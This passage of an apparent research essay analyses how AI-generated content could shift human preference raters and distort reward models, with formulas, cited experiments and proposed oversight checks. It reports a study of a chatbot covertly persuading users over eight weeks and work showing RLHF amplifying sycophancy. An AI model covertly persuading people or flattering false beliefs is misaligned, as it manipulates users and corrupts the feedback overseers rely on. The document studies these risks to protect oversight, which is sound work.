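Showing people their own earlier statement probably encourages them to agree with it, though. People like to appear consistent, and agreeing takes less effort than working out what has changed. In Wu's experiment, some raters even defended answers they had rejected, when the page presented those answers as their own choices. The test would have been stricter if people had written a new statement before seeing the old one.

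The edits also suggest more change than the 92% does. Participants could revise their statements, and 46.8% did. The edits averaged 121 characters added, deleted or replaced, though Kirk and colleagues call them small. That is about the length of a sentence, and the original statements were only two to five sentences long. Because the 2025 statements began as copies of the 2023 ones, comparing the two will tend to make preferences look stable.

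Even if people's general preferences stayed the same, their ratings could have changed. A rater might have asked for "accurate, balanced answers" in both years but changed their mind in between about whether an early scan is good advice. The study didn't have people rate the same answers again, so it can't show whether their ratings changed.

It does show how much verdicts vary within a single sitting. Participants talked with four models, then rated each one and ranked all four. The highest-rated model was ranked first only 69% of the time. A rater's verdicts in January and June would therefore differ somewhat even if nothing had influenced the rater in between.

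### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Randomly assigning people to different AI systems can isolate the effect of synthetic content. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

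Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Among 1,000 raters choosing between Answers A and B, shifts of the same size would change the total for one answer by about 10 votes in the covert case and 210 in the open one.

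The effect of an open conversation probably fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of political issues in Britain, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect that Velez and colleagues found faded at the same rate, the open conversation would, after a month, still have moved attitudes about four times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion did.

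This is some of the best evidence for the optimists, because it measures influence in everyday use and the effect is small. It doesn't show whether people can tell when a chatbot is influencing them. The average shift could be small because some participants noticed the chatbot's slant and resisted it, or because some noticed nothing but found its arguments unconvincing.

The chatbot could also argue only when the policy came up, so some participants may have seen few of its arguments. A rater who specialises in health questions would see claims about scans far more often. The chatbot had to change views that participants already held, whereas many people have no firm opinion about when to scan a sore back. But the rater mostly reads articles, and in the British study, conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written AI message.

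The gap between the two groups suggests that a chatbot the rater consults just before a verdict is a greater concern than a slant that appears occasionally over weeks. A rater who consults a chatbot has asked for an argument and is paying attention to it, much like the people in the open conversation.

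## What a shift shared by many raters does to the model trained on them

When a company pools thousands of labels, influences that push raters in opposite directions roughly cancel out. But if the scan articles push most raters the same way, collecting more labels can increase confidence in a wrong result.

### How scores become preferences

In the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, every answer has a score r. The chance that a rater prefers Answer A to Answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

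P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 0.2 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 55%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that this formula is only a local approximation to how people give feedback.

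The reward model has to estimate these scores from the labels. For each label, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. With plenty of labels and a flexible enough model, the gap between two answers' scores comes to reflect how often raters choose each one. If 55% of raters choose A over B, the model learns to score A 0.2 higher than B.

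### Adding a shift

Suppose months of reading have made raters favour answers that resemble familiar AI prose. Let f measure how strong the resemblance is, and let each unit of f add k to an answer's score:

P(A preferred to B) = σ[(r_A + k f_A) − (r_B + k f_B)] = σ[(r_A − r_B) + k(f_A − f_B)]

The shift affects the label only when the two answers differ in f, because the last term is zero when f is the same for both.

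A rater who becomes equally harsh towards both answers also gives the same pairwise labels as before. The Arena voters increasingly rejected both answers but ranked the models much as they used to, so they may have changed in a way that barely shows in pairwise labels.

Suppose Answer A, the better answer in the back-pain example, leads by 0.2. Answer B has one more unit of f, which shifts the comparison by k = 0.4 in B's favor. B now leads by 0.2, so the chance that a rater prefers the worse answer rises from 45% to 55%.

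That change is modest for one rater, but a majority vote magnifies it. The figures in the table apply when every rater has the same shift and otherwise votes independently.

| Number of raters | Majority picks the worse answer, no shift | Majority picks the worse answer, with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem rests on assumptions about voters' competence and independence. Adding voters makes the group's verdict more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and more likely to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. The shift moves the raters from above half to below half without making them any less independent.

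### Stress, partial shifts and correlated errors

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same mathematics for a different cause. They hypothesize that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation, especially when a user is in distress. Most public evidence on strain comes from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels.

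Their framework also covers shifts that affect only some of the labels:

observed chance = unshifted chance + share of labels affected × change in those labels

If the articles influenced 30% of the raters in the example, B's share would rise from 45% to 48%. Most raters would still choose A, but the reward model would learn a lead for A of 0.08 instead of 0.2. The lead would disappear if the articles influenced half the raters, and B would lead if they influenced more than half. If half the raters had a k of 0.4 and the other half had a k of −0.4, B's share would stay at about 45%.

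Raters can also make correlated errors without leaning in any particular direction overall. For example, a hundred people working for the same contractor might all read the same search summary before judging a question. The summary might favour the right answer this week and the wrong one next week. Statisticians express the loss of information as a smaller effective number of raters:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

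Here ρ is the correlation between raters' votes, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if the raters always vote alike. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters provide about as much information as nine independent ones (100 / 10.9). Hiring more raters from the same group can never raise the total above the equivalent of ten independent raters.

Suppose each rater again has a 45% chance of preferring B, with no shift. A hundred independent raters would produce a majority for B about 16% of the time. The correlation raises this to roughly 38%, because the group's vote varies much more from one question to the next. But the correlation leaves the average vote for B at 45%, whereas the shared shift raises it to 55%.

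Hiring raters from unconnected groups would therefore reduce correlated errors, but it wouldn't remove a shift that all the groups share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate AI outputs, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

### Why agreement gives no warning

Companies often check the quality of labels by having several people judge the same pair. The chance that two independent raters agree is:

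agreement = P² + (1 − P)²

Two raters chosen at random agree 50.5% of the time whether 45% or 55% of raters prefer the worse answer. Agreement depends on how far opinion is from an even split, whichever answer is ahead.

A stronger shift can make the labels look better. If k were 1 instead of 0.4, 69% of raters would prefer the worse answer and agreement would rise to 57%. Agreement may also rise when raters see the same AI suggestion, as in the experiment on vaccine quotes, where unanimous tags became much more common. A company that dropped raters for disagreeing with the majority would tend to keep those the articles had influenced.

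### How training can enlarge a small shift

When a company collects only one label per pair, there is no majority vote, so the reward model combines raters' judgments by learning what predicts their choices across thousands of questions. If raters keep preferring answers that resemble familiar AI prose, the model can learn to reward the resemblance itself.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for a different feature, agreement with a user's false belief. They show that only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can teach the reward model to favour agreement. For the same reason, the shift cancels when two answers have the same f.

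Training the original model against these scores can then exaggerate the preference. Under ideal conditions, the trained model's probability of writing an answer follows this rule:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r / λ)

λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write A or B, and λ is 0.1. With the unshifted scores, the trained model would write A 88% of the time when choosing between the two. With the shifted scores, it would write B 88% of the time. A ten-point change among raters has become a 76-point change in the model's answers.

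Even a small influence on raters could matter when two answers are equally good. If it raised the share of raters preferring B from 50% to 51%, the same calculation gives a model that writes B about 60% of the time. With a much stronger penalty (λ = 1), the model would write B only 51% of the time. The small effect of eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot is therefore less reassuring if a company optimises hard against its reward model, though real training only approximates this formula.

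Shapira and colleagues also tested the mechanism on existing reward models. For each question that included a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On about 30 to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Increasing the number of answers strengthened the reward model's existing tendency to favour agreement or correction, so the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others.

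### Do raters favour AI-like prose?

The value of 0.4 for k is invented, but there is evidence that raters favour some features that AI prose tends to have. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how typical a text is by the probability that a language model gives to its words. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the more typical answer tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. In a formula much like the one above, typicality had a weight of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to measure it. These weights aren't comparable with k because they are in different units.

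The same work shows that when many answers are equally good, a preference for typical text acts as a tiebreaker. The trained model then gives less varied answers, such as telling the same joke about coffee every time. Some of the preference could be reasonable, since two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity. Raters could also have had this preference before they read any synthetic content.

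Formatting is another candidate for f. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators and many reward models favour lists, bold text, links and emojis.

The sign of k may depend on whether raters recognise AI prose. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, ten annotators compared human and machine text across six datasets and preferred the human text in about half of cases. They tended to prefer the human text when they could clearly tell which text was human, and the machine text when they couldn't. With so few annotators, the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, k is negative for people who are good at spotting AI prose and positive for most others, and the two groups' effects would cancel only if they supplied similar numbers of labels.

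None of these studies tested whether reading synthetic content had changed the raters' preferences.

### What happened when Wu swapped labels

Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment described earlier, also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu took a public dataset of 160,800 training pairs, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a randomly selected share of them, trained reward models on the result, and tested the models on unaltered pairs. Because the swaps were deliberate, the experiment measures the effect of wrong labels, whatever their cause, but doesn't show that exposure to synthetic content produces any.

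The reward margin is the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Swapping 16.3% of labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6% halved it for Gemma, which has 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranked correctly, changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20%, and 4.5 with 30%.

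Random swaps explain this difference. If a share s of labels is swapped, a preference P becomes:

P after swaps = ½ + (1 − 2s)(P − ½)

If raters prefer the better answer 70% of the time, swapping 10% of the labels lowers that figure to 66%, and swapping 30% lowers it to 58%. The reward model should become less confident but should still rank the better answer first as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. A company that tracked only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal.

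Which labels were swapped also mattered. Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, but chose either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, the swaps on close pairs changed which answer scored higher on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the swaps on clear pairs and 44% for random swaps of half of all labels.

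Wu attributes this to close pairs, which provide a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. In Bradley-Terry training, a correct label pushes the model in proportion to the probability it still gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 45% when the right answer's reward score is 0.2 higher, and only 5% when it is 3 higher. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a swapped label on a clear pair also pushes the model strongly, in the wrong direction. Perhaps the many remaining pairs with fairly clear differences outweigh such mistakes, while few correct labels remain for learning the subtler distinctions.

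A shared shift also does most of its harm among close pairs. A k of 0.4 can reverse a lead of 0.2, but it only reduces a lead of 3 to 2.6, which lowers the better answer's share of votes from 95% to 93%. The shift reverses a close pair only when the worse answer has more of the favoured feature, so it is likely to damage the overall ranking less than swapping every close label would. But the errors it causes all reward the same feature.

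Finally, Wu tested whether swapped labels lead to worse answers. A model generated 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the candidate it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the selections. Choosing from more candidates helped less as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% it didn't help at all. Yet even the reward model trained on those labels gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew. With no information in its labels about which answers were better, that model tended to give longer answers higher scores.

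These results come from two small models and one dataset. Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the dataset's labels were wrong before any were swapped, so the total share of wrong labels was higher than the share of swaps. Larger reward models may tolerate more swaps, as Gemma tolerated more than DeBERTa.

### When random noise averages out

There is good evidence that reward models cope well with bad labels when the errors are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on labels that graded how much better one answer was than the other. They then replaced some of the labels with random grades. Accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% when a quarter were random and 75.7% when half were.

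They also tested what they call a "systematic shift", moving labels by one grade. Accuracy barely fell, and was 84.6% even when they moved every label. Unlike the shift in the scan example, this one wasn't shared, because each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors largely cancelled.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scaling trend the researchers were studying still appeared even though random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. They suspect it takes more labels for the noise to average out.

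The reply holds when errors are unrelated to the features of the answers and the better answer still comes out ahead on average. If 10% of labels in the scan example were swapped at random, the share favouring the worse answer would rise from 45% to 46%, and enough labels would still show that A is better. With the shared shift, 55% of labels favour the worse answer, so collecting more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong preference.

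Errors are also harder to filter out when they depend on what raters are judging. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with simulated teachers whose mistakes depended on features of the behaviour they compared. Methods that work for uniform noise often failed to identify these mistakes, because the mistakes form a pattern that looks like a real preference.

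Real raters' inconsistencies may also skew the results. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts to an AI system were. One rater gave 100 out of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict of harmful or not harmful on 18.6% of prompts.

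The two halves gave different average ratings, which suggests that inconsistency was not only random noise around a shared opinion. But part of the gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The less consistent raters may also have had a different but legitimate view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting them would produce a better reward model.

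## Checks that do not depend on overseers' own reports

If most raters' judgments shift in the same way, the raters will still agree about as often as before, so a company can't detect the shift by comparing their ratings with one another at a single moment. It can instead compare their ratings with their own earlier ones, with those of raters who saw different material, or with an AI system's labels.

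### Frozen references

The simplest check is to keep a few saved answers in the queue and have people rate them again every month. Suppose that in January 45% of raters prefer the answer recommending an early scan, and in June 55% do. The answers haven't changed, so either the raters have changed their minds or different people are rating.

Chen and colleagues tested whether such references can also correct ratings. They took 18 unchanged models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how the share of "both are bad" votes moved from month to month on pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that movement from the votes on the model's own pairs:

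corrected change = change on the model's own pairs − change on all other unchanged pairs

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month across all 18. Afterwards the average was 0.19 points, and only three models still seemed to be getting significantly worse. The correction did not guarantee this result, because the reference votes never involved the model being corrected. The result means the drift was mostly common to all the models.

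Chen and colleagues also suggest saving the prompts and answers together, which would rule out harder questions as a cause of the drift.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar correction in their two-round study of scientists, who rated one idea in both rounds. After the first round, they tuned an AI evaluator to the scientists' ratings and used it to pick the AI-generated ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher out of 10 than the first set, but the scientists also rated the repeated idea 0.44 points higher. After subtracting each scientist's change on that idea, the apparent gain from tuning became a loss of 0.156 points.

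The gain disappeared after the correction, but the corrected figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.766 to 0.454, so a real gain larger than the original 0.29 is still possible. Each person's correction relied on two noisy ratings of one idea, and repeating four ideas instead of one would have roughly halved that noise. The repeated idea was human-written, so the method assumes that the scientists' standards shifted by the same amount for AI-generated ideas as for human-written ones.

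A frozen reference shows that ratings moved, but not whether the old or the new standard was right. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores under both the old standard and the current one.

References also can't be used to detect shifts that happened before the first rating. If the scan articles persuaded most raters in 2025 and the company saved its first answers in 2026, the ratings could stay steady even though they were wrong. The saved answers also have to cover the right subject, because a change of mind about scans won't show up in ratings of programming questions.

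### Random assignment

To find out whether synthetic content caused a change, a company has to control who sees it. A test for the scan articles could work like this:

1. All the raters judge a set of saved back-pain pairs, mixed in with their other work.
2. A few weeks later, as a separate reading task, each rater gets one of three sets of articles at random: AI-written articles recommending early scans, human-written articles recommending the same thing, or AI-written articles on another subject.
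3. Everyone judges the saved pairs again the next day and three months later. For each pair they choose the better answer, and also say whether each answer is acceptable.

Comparing the first group with the third measures the effect of reading AI-written articles in favour of scans. Comparing the first with the second shows whether those articles had more influence than human-written ones making the same point. Chen and colleagues propose a related experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI systems and then rate the same saved answers, with a delayed follow-up.

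The number of raters needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of two groups that prefer Answer B, the usual approximation is:

raters per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| Share preferring B without the articles | Share preferring B with them | Raters per group, one judgment each |
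|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 265 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |

The last row matches the effect of eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot, about one percentage point. The company would need fewer raters if each judged several pairs, but the reduction is limited because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. With 20 pairs each and a correlation of 0.1 between a person's judgments, it would need about 5,700 raters per group. At that correlation, it would need at least 3,900 per group no matter how many pairs each rater judged. The ratings from step 1 would help by removing some of the stable differences between people.

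A company with a few hundred raters could therefore detect a large influence but would probably miss a one-point shift, which heavy optimisation can magnify.

The same formula applies to frozen references. If raters reject both answers 17.1% of the time and the share rises by 1.71 points a month, as on Arena, about 250 votes on each occasion are enough to detect six months of drift. Detecting one month of drift takes about 7,900 votes on each occasion.

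This test would give people poor medical advice, and some might act on it. The company could ask for consent, warn that some articles may be misleading, and correct the claims point by point at the end, though a warning might reduce the influence the test is meant to measure. Testing a harmless preference, such as a taste for bulleted lists, would avoid that risk. Either way, the result applies only to the articles the company chose, which may be unlike what its raters read at home.

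### Judging before the AI output appears

Some annotation projects now have people make their own judgments before anyone considers an AI system's output. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators read short sentences in eleven languages and marked what each implied about the speaker, such as being an adult or a vegetarian. The team had them judge first because it was concerned that a model's suggestions would anchor them.

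Having raters judge before they see synthetic content can also help measure its influence. If a rater chooses between two answers, reads an AI critique, and then chooses again, the difference between the two choices estimates the critique's effect on that rater. The estimate may be too low, because people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

The Duolingo project also shows how AI can influence a judgment before an annotator starts work. The team had used GPT-4o to help refine the annotation guidelines, showing it up to 50 positive and 50 negative examples per language and asking it to find recurring cues. Language experts then reviewed its suggestions. The definition of "adult", which had centred on things like alcohol, coffee and having a spouse, grew to include professional, financial and civic responsibilities. An annotator following the new definition could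 apply an idea that partly came from a model without seeing any model output.

The later checks also used AI output. A senior expert conducted random audits and reviewed selected cases in which the annotator and a model disagreed. Because every label was either yes or no, correcting the annotator's label in one of these cases always changed it to the model's answer. Gao and colleagues limited such changes by keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

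Judging before seeing AI output does not protect against the influence of earlier reading. The rater who spent the spring reading articles about scans is influenced by them in the first verdict as well as the second. A rater comparing AI answers also cannot judge before seeing any AI output, because the answers are the output. The closest equivalent would be to write down what a good answer should say before reading answers A and B.

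### Recording AI use as it happens

People who had written up a chatbot's idea in their own words usually remembered it a week later as their own. A log doesn't depend on that memory. Zindulka and colleagues mention HaLLMark, a writing tool that records a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions, and IdeationWeb, which colours human and AI ideas differently in a diagram. They point out that people may have to account for their AI use long afterwards. A journal might ask about a manuscript drafted before it had a disclosure rule, and a court might ask months after a filing.

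A rating interface could likewise record when a critique appeared, how long it stayed on the screen and what the rater chose next. It should also save the suggestions the rater rejected, since some writers in the replay interviews had shaped their essays by arguing against suggestions they rejected.

A log shows whether raters opened the critique, but not whether it changed their verdicts. If raters who open the critique choose B more often, they may have opened it mostly on questions where they were already unsure. The company could test for influence by hiding the critique on a random selection of questions and comparing the verdicts. The log would still not cover chatbots that raters use on their phones or anything they read outside working hours.

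### Provenance marks and the EU's labelling rules

For material from elsewhere, an overseer would need some sign that an AI system produced it. The European Union now requires such signs under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains two separate duties:

- Companies that provide generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that those systems produce. Software can detect these marks, but readers generally can't.
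- Organisations and professionals who use AI must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, including public health.

Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period has ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), and companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

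The exemptions make the rules less useful to overseers. Text needs no visible label if someone with relevant knowledge has examined its substance, or if an editor has real control over it, though a spelling check doesn't count. An AI-written article about scans would need a label if a website published it unread, but not if a doctor had reviewed it. That is sensible as a guide to accuracy, but a rater can't tell from missing labels whether eleven articles are independent of the model under review. The rules also don't require labels on anything generated before 2 August 2026. Source code needs no machine-readable mark, so the marking requirement doesn't help programmers who review AI-written code.

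Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists the two layers of marking that the code generally asks for: digitally signed metadata, or information stored with a file, and an imperceptible watermark in the content. Metadata is easily lost when someone copies a paragraph to another page. A text watermark slightly changes the model's choice of words, in a pattern that software can test for.

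*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan to watermark text from future Claude models. The watermark indicates how likely it is that Claude was involved but doesn't identify a user or a chat, and readers can't tell marked text from unmarked text. One of the code's lead drafters said that watermarking harms only very short texts, those under 200 tokens, or about 150 words. A chatbot's one-line verdict on Answers A and B is far shorter than that.

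A visible label can change the rater's verdict in June only if the article has one, the rater notices it in March and still connects it with the claim in June, and it gives the rater a reason to doubt the claim. As earlier sections described, readers often don't remember such labels, and labels that say only "AI" do little to make a message less persuasive. The rater can't notice an invisible mark unless a browser or website displays it.

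Marks may be more useful to companies than to readers. With a rater's consent, a program on their computer could count the marked articles they open and use a detector on unmarked pages. The count of marked articles would provide the record of exposure that the Arena data lack. A detector that misses a quarter of AI-written articles would give too low a count, but it could still distinguish heavy readers of synthetic content from light ones. Neither method would detect an AI system's ideas when a person has put them in their own words.

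### Testing whether a chatbot chose the labels

Since preference labels contain no text for a detector to analyse, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for agreement between raters that an AI system's labels can't explain. The company first has a language model label the same questions. It then groups the questions by the model's answer and, within each group, calculates a score for each rater:

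score = agreement with another rater on the same question − agreement with that rater's answer to a different question

This example uses only the questions on which the model picked B, and assumes that honest raters pick B on 65% of them. Two honest raters might agree 70% of the time on the same question, because they tend to spot the same exceptions. On two different questions, they would agree about 55% of the time by chance (0.65² + 0.35²). Their score is the difference, about 0.15. A rater who copies the model always picks B on these questions, so they agree with an honest rater 65% of the time whether the questions match or not, and score zero.

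The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, replacing some of the real raters with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. Under this method, a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen simulated one about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% under the older methods. The older methods give higher scores to raters who agree with others, so they do worse as copiers, who agree with one another, become more common.

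The other 15% is a good reason not to dismiss anyone on this score alone. The test works best when the company has correctly guessed which model the raters are using. It can fail if raters form their own view and then blend it with the chatbot's, as many chatbot users presumably do. The language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may come closer to the pattern of agreement among people, which would make their use harder to detect.

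It also doesn't test for influence from reading. If months of reading articles had brought a rater's honest opinions close to the model's, that rater would get a low score even if they had never used a chatbot. If the articles had instead moved all the raters towards a view the model doesn't share, they would score well, because the model's labels couldn't explain their agreement with one another.

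### Choosing raters by tested skill

A company can also test people before it hires them. A few people recognise AI-written articles almost perfectly, but neither their confidence nor how often they use AI reliably identifies them. The company would therefore have to give candidates a mixture of human and synthetic texts, then count how many synthetic texts they identify and how many human texts they mistake for synthetic ones.

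Some people will pass a short test by guessing. A random guesser has a 2.1% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right, so about 21 of 1,000 unskilled applicants would pass. A second test of the same length would usually remove all of them. The company would also have to repeat the test as models change, because the clues that even experts rely on can stop working.

Raters who are good at spotting synthetic articles can still believe what the articles claim. They may also dislike AI prose enough to mark down good answers written in that style. For factual work, it makes more sense to test raters' judgments directly by including questions with established answers. A rater who thinks that ordinary back pain calls for an early scan will get a question about it wrong, wherever the belief came from. This method covers only subjects that have established answers and that the company thought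 to include.

### If everyone has already been exposed

These checks may come too late if synthetic content has already influenced everyone's judgments. Hiring new people may not help. On Arena, newcomers' first votes also became harsher over time, so whatever changed voters' standards had apparently affected many people before they joined.

Random assignment still works in this situation, because it needs two groups with different amounts of exposure, not a group with none. What it measures is the effect of additional exposure, which may be much smaller than the effect of the first. If belief rises with the logarithm of the number of exposures, as it roughly did in the trivia experiments, then eleven more articles would have only about a quarter of the effect on someone who had already read eleven:

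log(23/12) / log(12) ≈ 0.26

A test that found almost nothing could therefore mean that the articles have little influence, or that they had most of it years ago.

Researchers could avoid this problem by using claims that nobody has read before, such as advice about an invented medical device. Every rater would start unexposed, and the false claims would be less likely to harm anyone afterwards. The experiment would measure how easily synthetic articles change raters' judgments on a new subject, but not how much such articles have already changed their judgments about scans.

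Old ratings could help with the second question. A company that kept its preference labels from before ChatGPT, along with the prompts and answers, could have today's raters judge the same pairs. A large difference between the old and new judgments would reveal a shift that frozen references started today would miss. But since then medical advice may have changed, different people may be doing the rating, and raters have seen what better AI systems can do, so the comparison couldn't show how much of the difference came from synthetic content.
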